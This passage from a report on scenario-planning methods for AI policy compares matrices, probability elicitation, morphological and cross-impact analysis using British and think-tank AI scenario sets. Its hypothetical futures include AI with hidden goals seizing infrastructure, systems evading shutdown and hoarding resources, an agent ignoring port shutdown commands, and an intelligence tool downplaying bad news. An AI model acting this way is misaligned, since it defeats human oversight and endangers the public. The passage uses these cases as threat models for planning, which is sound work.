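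METR puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If a planner now moved the slow pole to a working month, or 160 hours, models would need about 2.6 doublings to reach it from 27 hours. At the present pace, they would reach it in August 2027. Even if doubling slowed to once a year, they would pass it in the middle of 2029, three years before the ministry's horizon. The ministry's own slow pole is more durable because it describes a change in the rate of progress and gives a date for it. Officials cannot rule it out before 2028, but they can change their plans if they see it becoming less likely.

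Fixing the scenarios at a single date hides movement between them. Suppose the lead has a 10% chance of changing hands in each of the six years from 2027 to 2032. The chance of at least one change is then 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. The chance that the lead changes hands but is back with the original leader in 2032 is about 10%. On the grid, that future looks the same as one in which the lead never changed. The ministry, however, might have sold its data centre in 2028, needed it badly in 2030 and signed expensive contracts just before the original leader recovered. Its plan could do well in all four end states and still fail during a transition between them.

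### One good future, one bad and two mixed

If a client prefers one pole of each axis, the grid will contain one future with both preferred outcomes, one with neither, and two with just one of them. The OECD's matrix has this form, and OpenAI's is close to it. The names of Perța's four scenarios suggest the same pattern.

The Carnegie and Clingendael matrices don't fit this pattern. Fast progress is neither good nor bad in itself for a middle power, and none of the Clingendael quadrants is simply the good one. Five matrices are too few to show how common the pattern is, but they suggest that it comes from the choice of axes rather than the grid itself. Planners can avoid it by choosing at least one axis on which the client doesn't prefer either end.

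Calling one quadrant the best is worth avoiding because people look less hard at a future they want. In the worked example, the ministry would probably call fast progress with an American lead its best quadrant. But that quadrant contains 28 of the 40 units of expected loss from losing control, because it is the most likely of the futures with fast progress. The other 12 are in the quadrant where China leads, which is where an official looking for danger would search first.

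### The argument about attaching probabilities

The obvious remedy is to write a probability in each box, but planners in the intuitive logics tradition reasonably object. They want managers to take unfamiliar futures seriously, and a manager who sees "6%" beside a story may stop reading. Wack's colleagues at Shell had to overcome the same habit of dismissing such futures before 1973. Once a team has agreed on numbers, its members may also defend them instead of looking for futures they have missed.

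*Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* (Derbyshire, 2016) supports the reply with a theory from the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Shackle thought probability suited decisions that people can repeat many times under similar conditions. Crucial decisions, in contrast, change the circumstances so much that nobody can face the same choice again. For example, a government that develops a new weapon provokes its enemies to develop their own, and the situation it was deciding about no longer exists. For such decisions, Shackle proposed asking how hard an outcome is to believe, or how surprised one would be if it happened.

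Degrees of surprise have an advantage over probabilities for scenario teams. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so a new future can gain probability only if the others lose some. Degrees of surprise have no fixed total, so a team could add a rogue AI to its list and find it unsurprising without believing any less in a Chinese lead. But budgets are limited. If the ministry can afford only the stockpile or the agreement with Washington, it needs to know which future is more likely, and it can't learn that from a list of futures that are all unsurprising.

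Shackle's argument also applies more strongly to some governments than to others. If Washington tightens export controls or starts a Manhattan Project for AI, it changes the race it is trying to predict. A medium-sized ally that buys computing capacity changes the race very little, so its decision depends mostly on predicting what others will do, which is much closer to ordinary forecasting.

*Value of Precision* (2017) describes a related objection from foreign-policy analysts, who argue that world politics is too complex for meaningful numbers and that numbers make guesses look more rigorous than they are. It quotes Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asking what really separates a six-in-ten chance from a seven-in-ten chance. Often there is no real difference, but for the stockpile the ministry only has to decide whether the chance is above or below 10%. Analysts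 who could never choose between 60% and 70% might easily agree about that.

The evidence on long-range forecasts partly supports the sceptics. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored experts' answers to questions from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, some of which did not resolve until 2022. They chose these subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, because both change slowly and for reasons that experts understand. Accuracy fell faster on subjects where expertise had given no advantage even in the short run. AI in 2032 lacks the slow change and well-understood causes that made those questions manageable, so the ministry should expect its numbers to be less accurate.

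Even a poor probability estimate is better than an unstated one, because critics can challenge it. A ministry that buys the stockpile is acting as if the chance were at least 10%, whether or not anybody has said so. Calling a scenario "plausible" still implies a probability, since Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues found that people treat the word much like "probable".

The objection is therefore a good reason to delay asking for probabilities, but not to avoid asking altogether. The ministry's officials could write and discuss all four stories first, without numbers. Each official could then estimate the odds privately, so that a general's opinion does not sway everyone else's. To expose partition dependence, half of them could judge the four boxes directly while the other half judge pace first and then the lead given each pace. If the two halves disagree widely, the layout of the form is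 affecting their estimates. Asking for ranges instead of single figures would not remove the problem, since two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that people's lowest and highest estimates also depended on the categories.

The officials should also set aside some probability for futures outside the grid. It should be more than feels natural, because people allowed too little for "all other causes" when they estimated why a car would not start.

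The appliedAI Institute uses its probabilities to sort policies. Of its 33 proposed measures, it marks 20 as "no regret", meaning worth doing at any speed of progress. It labels another eight, including preparation for AI-powered cyberattacks, "Conditional (95%)" because they are meant for either Continued or Accelerated Pace. The last five, such as emergency plans for sudden job losses, are meant only for Accelerated Pace and are labelled 45%. If the three scenarios had been shown as equal boxes, a reader would have taken those figures to be 67% and 33%, and might have put off the cyber preparations, thinking the country had a two-in-three chance of needing them.

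The labels give the probability that a country will need a measure, but not its price or the loss it prevents, so they aren't enough to decide whether a measure is worth buying. Loss of control has no separate projection, because the three projections differ only in speed. But the institute dates its estimates, most recently to August 2026, and plans to keep revising them. A minister who thinks the probability of Plateau is 20% rather than 5% can say so, and can see at once that the "Conditional" measures would then be needed with a probability of at most 80%.

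## Methods that keep more than two uncertainties

Planners who use morphological analysis keep every important uncertainty until late in the process. They give each one two or more possible outcomes, list every combination, and remove those whose outcomes can't occur together. Then they write stories for a handful of the rest. This method can bring back a driving force that the ministry dropped when it chose its axes, whereas attaching probabilities to the four boxes only changes how much each box counts.

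Planners usually judge the outcomes in pairs, because one impossible pair rules out every combination that contains it. The top five forces on the ministry's ranked list make 32 combinations. If the ministry decided that slow progress could not go with an alignment failure, it would delete eight of them. Working in pairs saves more effort as the list grows. Nine yes-or-no questions produce 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of answers to check.

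### Britain's two sets of scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has published two sets of AI scenarios. Officials did most of the work on the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, in 2023, working quickly so that it could inform the AI Safety Summit that November. GO-Science published it in April 2025.

With help from more than 70 experts, the officials listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, level of use and global cooperation. They gave each of the five two extreme outcomes for 2030, a simplification they called "unrealistically binary" but needed to keep the number of combinations to a manageable 32. They then tested every outcome against every other, which left 13 combinations. Experts voted for the five combinations they found most diverse and interesting.

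Besides filtering for consistency, the officials deliberately left out largely benign futures, because the scenarios had to exclude any new action by the British government and most of the experts thought a good outcome would require new policies. A reader therefore can't infer from five troubled futures that a good one is unlikely.

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced the set. It separated job losses from AI adoption, bringing the number of uncertainties to six, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all of them. The scores are relative to what seems plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI much better than mid-2026 systems.

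| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, the AI market has a correction, and organisations limit what they let AI do. In Open Frontier, progress is equally slow, but open-weight models nearly match the best closed ones. Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

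In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most decisions, unemployment is stable and allies agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, firms replace staff on a large scale, and much of the profit leaves Britain. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost every intellectual task from 2029, and the leading system has hidden goals and control over critical infrastructure.

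The "Security" axis covers both whether people can control AI systems and how much damage malicious users do with them. The 2023 work had placed misuse under the uncertainty about how people use AI. Now a low score can have two different causes. Take-Off scores 1 mainly because its leading system is misaligned, although that system resists attempts to get past its safeguards and developers have stopped releasing open weights. Open Frontier scores 2 largely because criminals and hostile states have powerful tools. These causes call for different preparations, and a ministry would have to read the stories as well as the scores to know which it needs.

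### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with 25 parameters that could change an important decision. It cut them to nine by choosing the most causally independent ones. For example, it dropped a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because its effects would come through other parameters, such as US-China rivalry. It also dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

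| Parameter | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably does common office tasks of more than five steps on its own |
| Automated AI research | AI could make AI research at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI to its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
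| Narrow US lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations |
| Escalating US-China rivalry | Both governments run very large projects to win a decisive advantage |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, restrict the most powerful AI |

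Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The Centre describes four rules for cutting them down.

The first removes the 128 combinations that have neither automated AI research nor scalable alignment. The reasoning is that without automated research, AI is less likely to become capable enough for misalignment to be a critical concern.

A second rule excludes futures that have both a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, unless there is a multilateral agreement. These conditions contradict each other when the front-runner is American, because a developer can't be both more and less than a year ahead. But if a negative US lead counts as less than a year, the rule also excludes a future in which a Chinese developer is two years ahead of everyone, which is the future a ministry worried about China would most want to examine.

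The third rule is explicitly about relevance. The Centre chose to concentrate on futures where people misuse powerful open-weight models, and says it dropped those without large-scale misuse even though they were not unlikely. However, this explanation is printed beside the opposite combination, open-weight models with inadequate guardrails. The fourth rule removes futures that combine escalating US-China rivalry with AI research that is not automated, since governments would probably not treat slower AI progress as a national-security priority.

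Together these rules keep 210 of the 512 combinations (5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4). The count is the same whichever way one reads the third rule. The Centre then used judgment to group the remaining combinations into ten main narratives, and revised them with a group of 20 experts. The five resulting scenarios, Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, have two endings each.

Özcan and colleagues then place the five scenarios on a chart with two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development. They say these dimensions are "not precisely defined" and the positions are approximate. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* calls the same two dimensions the "key variables". Unlike the Dutch team's scaffold, these axes were added last, as a guide for readers. They make the scenarios easier to grasp, but a minister who looks only at the chart learns nothing about alignment,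 guardrails or open-weight models.

### Whether alignment can vary separately from pace

The wider method has separated alignment from capability pace only in part. The British scores show where the two can vary separately.

| British set | Security or safety where capability is 1 | Where capability is 3 or 4 | Where capability is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 work | 4 | 2 and 5 | 1 and 4 |
| 2026 update | 2 and 4 | 4 and 5 | 1 |

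Two scenarios in the 2023 work had the most capable AI but very different safety scores. The update merged them into Take-Off and lowered the safety score of one from 4 to 1. There was good reason for this, since both scenarios already covered misalignment, and in the one that had scored 4, nobody could evaluate a leading system across all its uses. But no scenario in the update combines the most capable AI with reliable control, while the Ottawa workshop kept such futures.

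The update usefully includes the milder loss of control that had no scenario of its own in Ottawa. In Open Frontier, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown, even though skilled people still outperform AI at strategy and other open-ended work.

The experts' reasoning also shows that safety need not rise or fall steadily with capability. According to GO-Science, they thought high capability fitted best with less safety, because precautions tend to lag behind fast progress. They thought low capability also fitted with less safety, because a wide variety of weaker systems would be hard to regulate and easy to misuse.

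The Centre's first rule does the opposite of the British update, because it lets alignment vary where progress is fast but not where it is slow. Scalable alignment has been solved in all 42 of the remaining combinations without automated research, and in half of the 168 with automated research.

This goes further than the Centre's argument supports. If alignment matters less without automated research, a team could merge "solved" and "unsolved" and leave the question open. Deleting "unsolved" leaves only futures where researchers have solved the harder problem but not the easier one. The definition is also narrow. An intelligence tool that has learned to play down bad news is misaligned, but people can still judge its work, so the parameter doesn't cover it.

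The published stories do let alignment vary when AI progress is fast. Take-off has two endings, The Cognitive Revolution and Loss of Control, and the Centre gives them identical scores for the automation of AI research from 2029. In Loss of Control, AI systems try to consolidate their own power. Readers can compare a world in which people lose control with one that has equally capable AI but a different outcome. No quadrant of the ministry's first matrix allowed this comparison.

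### Scoring how outcomes affect each other

In morphological analysis, a team asks whether two outcomes can exist together. In cross-impact balance analysis, the team also scores how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders the others. It can then reject a future in which every pair of outcomes looks possible but the combined influence of the others works against one outcome. Lazurko used the method to build scenarios of resilience in the Red River Basin.

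Suppose the ministry applies the method to three uncertainties: whether progress is fast or slow, whether the gap between the United States and China is narrow or wide, and whether people keep or lose control of AI. Its officials score each influence from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). The opposite pole gets the same score with the sign reversed, so if a narrow gap adds 2 to fast progress, it subtracts 2 from slow progress. The scores below are invented.

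| If this is true | Effect on fast progress | Effect on a narrow gap | Effect on keeping control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | | +1 | −1 |
| Slow progress | | −1 | +1 |
| Narrow gap | +2 | | −1 |
| Wide gap | −2 | | +1 |
| People keep control | +1 | 0 | |
| People lose control | −1 | 0 | |

To test a future, the officials add up the scores that each of its parts receives from the others. One future combines fast progress, a narrow gap and people keeping control. Fast progress receives 2 + 1 = 3, and the narrow gap receives 1 + 0 = 1, so both have support. But keeping control receives −1 − 1 = −2, which means losing control receives +2. The officials reject this future because fast progress and a narrow gap support losing control instead.

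A future passes if none of its three outcomes scores lower than its opposite. In this small example, control depends entirely on the pace of progress, and only two of the eight possible futures pass: fast progress with a narrow gap and control lost, and slow progress with a wide gap and control kept.

An official might object that faster AI would also speed up research on controlling AI, and change the effect of fast progress on keeping control from −1 to +1. Keeping control then scores +1 − 1 = 0 in the rejected future, and losing it also scores 0. Because they tie, both versions pass, and there are now three consistent futures. Changing one score was enough to let control vary when progress is fast. The official who chose the score can explain why, and a colleague who disagrees can see how it affects the result.

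This transparency takes a lot of work. A full table for the Centre's nine parameters would need 288 scores, or 144 if the poles mirror each other as they do here. Officials would have little evidence for many of them.

### Finding the conditions in which a plan fails

A team can also begin with a plan and look for the conditions in which it fails. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out this approach, called scenario discovery, in 2010. It works in five steps:

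1. Analysts build a computer model that connects the plan and the uncertainties to a result.
2. They define what counts as failure.
3. They run the model hundreds or thousands of times with different values for the uncertainties.
4. An algorithm searches for a simple set of conditions that includes most of the failures and few of the successes.
5. People check whether those conditions make sense and turn them into a scenario.

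Imagine the ministry tests its plan for keeping ports open during cyberattacks. It defines failure as a major port closing for more than a week. The model includes the pace of AI capability, the national lead, the lag of open-weight models, the time port companies take to repair software, and whether AI agents obey shutdown commands. Suppose the plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs.

The algorithm finds that failures are concentrated in runs where open models are less than six months behind the best closed ones and repairs take more than 30 days. Of the 180 runs that meet both conditions, 150 fail. Those 150 are 75% of all failures (the conditions' coverage) and 83% of the runs that meet the conditions (their density). The algorithm leaves out national lead because in these runs the plan fails about as often whichever country leads.

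The analysts then search the other 50 failures and find that, in most of them, an AI agent running port schedules ignored a shutdown command. Alignment failure therefore becomes a scenario without having to rank among the top two uncertainties. In the workshop, the ministry ranked its uncertainties by judgment before testing any plan, whereas this method uses the plan's failures to determine which uncertainties matter.

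However, the model can only show dangers that its builders included. If they assume that every agent obeys, no run will produce a rogue one. Computer-derived scenarios helped the water managers in southern California, but engineers understand reservoirs much better than anyone understands loss of control over AI in 2032. A ministry would therefore get more reliable results for repair times and spare equipment than for the behaviour of a superintelligence.

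### What comparisons of the methods have found

Researchers have mostly compared methods by the scenarios they produce, which is easier to measure than whether the methods improve decisions. Much of the evidence comes from energy and environmental research, where scenario thinking is central to work on the future, according to Guivarch et al.

In 2009 Andrew Curry and Wendy Schultz, helped by volunteers, applied four methods to the drivers and interviews from a finished project on the future of civil society. One was the two-by-two matrix. The others were causal layered analysis, in which people look for the beliefs and myths beneath visible events; the Manoa approach, in which they follow several emerging changes far into the future; and scenario archetypes, in which they use stock patterns such as growth and collapse.

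*Roads Less Travelled*, which Metafuture (2015) included in a collection on causal layered analysis, applied different methods to the same material. The methods produced different stories and insights, and the participants experienced them differently. Since the material was the same, the choice of method probably explains much of the difference. But this was one exploratory exercise, and it doesn't establish which method a ministry should prefer.

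Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler (2012) used cross-impact balances to check the greenhouse-gas emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They found that the four main storylines varied widely in internal consistency. The experts who wrote the scenarios had also under-represented one highly consistent type of future, in which economies develop by burning a great deal of carbon. Experts planning for AI could make the same mistake, though this study can't show how often.

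Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, describe two common faults in sets of scenarios: all the scenarios stay close to business as usual, or the set mixes cautious and extreme ones arbitrarily. They developed a mathematical method for choosing scenarios that differ as much as possible, and found that a set of storylines used in climate research could have been more diverse.

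A simple version of such a measure adds up the differences between two scenarios' scores. On the six British axes, the largest possible total is 24 points. Slow Burn and Take-Off are 17 points apart, while Transformation Economy and Take-Off are eight apart. A team that wanted more variety would look first at the second pair. It might still keep both scenarios, because three of the eight points come from security, which could matter more to the team than the other axes.

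Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015), in *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques*, designed their search to be robust to disagreement about which differences between scenarios matter. They also implemented it in software, which the agricultural research network CGIAR and its partners used for regional scenarios about food security and the environment.

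A diverse set of scenarios can still miss the conditions that would make a particular plan fail. In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) therefore choose scenarios that both expose a policy's weaknesses and cover a broad range of futures. The ministry could keep the scenario in which slow repairs close its ports, then add others as unlike it as possible.

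### Cheaper repairs to a matrix

A ministry with two days and no modellers can still improve its matrix, most obviously by adding a third axis, as in Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds. If the ministry added control of AI to capability pace and national lead, it would have eight futures but need only six stories. The lead made little difference to its plans once people had lost control, so it could write the original four stories and add two about loss of control, one with fast progress and one with slow.

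A ministry could also keep the four scenarios and test each against the same shock. The Government Office for Science recommends three kinds of shock: a policy fails when officials expected it to work, a trend stops when they expected it to continue, or something happens that they didn't expect. Its example of a failed policy is that agreed safety checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general AI system in every application. The ministry could, for instance, ask what would happen in each scenario if an AI agent took over the scheduling software at its largest port and ignored commands to shut down.

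| Quadrant | What happens after the shock |
|---|---|
| Fast, United States leads | Washington switches off the models it supplies until engineers find the fault, so the ministry loses its best tools as well as its port |
| Fast, China leads | American suppliers are a generation behind and cannot stop the agent, and the best technical help is in Beijing |
| Slow, United States leads | Engineers remove the agent within a month, and the half-empty national data centre runs a backup system |
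| Slow, China leads | Engineers have to inspect large numbers of Chinese-made cranes and vehicles before the port can reopen |

In all four quadrants, the port needs staff who can work without the software. The ministry also learns that an agreement with Washington could make the first case worse unless the deal guarantees access during an emergency. An exercise like this might take an afternoon, but because of partition dependence, officials may still give the danger less weight than they would if it had its own box.

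A branching tree needs more planning than a shock but makes it easier to leave out questions that don't matter. The Ottawa workshop used one to avoid writing separate American and Chinese versions of a rogue superintelligence. The Centre for Future Generations adds branches later, inside each scenario. In its Plateau scenario, a leading company begins an enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, investors leave, and cheap AI gradually becomes part of daily life. In the other, the run succeeds, and a few months later a rival releases an open-weight model of similar ability. Hackers remove the open-weight model's safeguards and use it to attack retailers and local governments.

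The point where the endings diverge is also a warning sign. A ministry that reads Plateau knows to watch the results of the largest training runs, and then how long open models take to catch up. The second ending also makes non-state actors central to a scenario about slow progress, although the Centre's chart has no axis for them.

For a ministry that has already built a matrix, the tree is the best of these ways to account for loss of control, because it gives that danger its own storyline without doubling the number of futures. The shock is better when the ministry wants to check many dangers quickly.

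### What the extra uncertainties cost

The main risk of morphological analysis is that important judgments look like routine checks. Everyone in a workshop can see that a matrix has only two axes and ask what it leaves out, but fewer people will ask why a table of 512 combinations contains no future in which progress is slow and alignment is unsolved. Teams can reduce the risk by publishing each rule that excludes a combination and saying whether the combination is impossible, unlikely or irrelevant. The Centre largely does this, so readers can find its mistakes and debatable choices.

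However, Wright and colleagues argue that dividing a hard problem into parts lets specialists contribute where they know most and leaves a record of their thinking. If a matrix workshop excludes alignment failure, the only record of why may be a single vote on the axes.

The work also takes time. The Centre needed eight months, from August 2024 to April 2025, to complete its scenarios, and had to revise them along the way for Donald Trump's return to the presidency and strong new models from China. A two-day matrix workshop is much easier to repeat when AI changes. But speed doesn't depend only on the method, since the British officials moved quickly in 2023 and then took more than a year to publish.

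Large sets are also hard to remember and use. The British table contains 30 scores, and the Centre's five scenarios have ten endings. The Centre aimed for no more than about ten narratives to avoid overwhelming its readers, and its two-axis chart serves the same purpose. Neither organisation gives probabilities, so a reader who considers the five British scenarios equally likely would assign 40% to slow progress, 40% to continued progress and 20% to a take-off, simply because of how many scenarios each has.

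People who use a large set of scenarios may cut it down. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This was reasonable for a department asking how hospitals could benefit from advanced AI, but it removed Open Frontier, the scenario in which relatively weak AI escapes control and open models help criminals most. Augmented Growth scores 3 for capability and 5 for security, Transformation Economy scores 3 and 4, and Take-Off scores 5 and 1, so the remaining scenarios include insecure AI only where AI is most capable.
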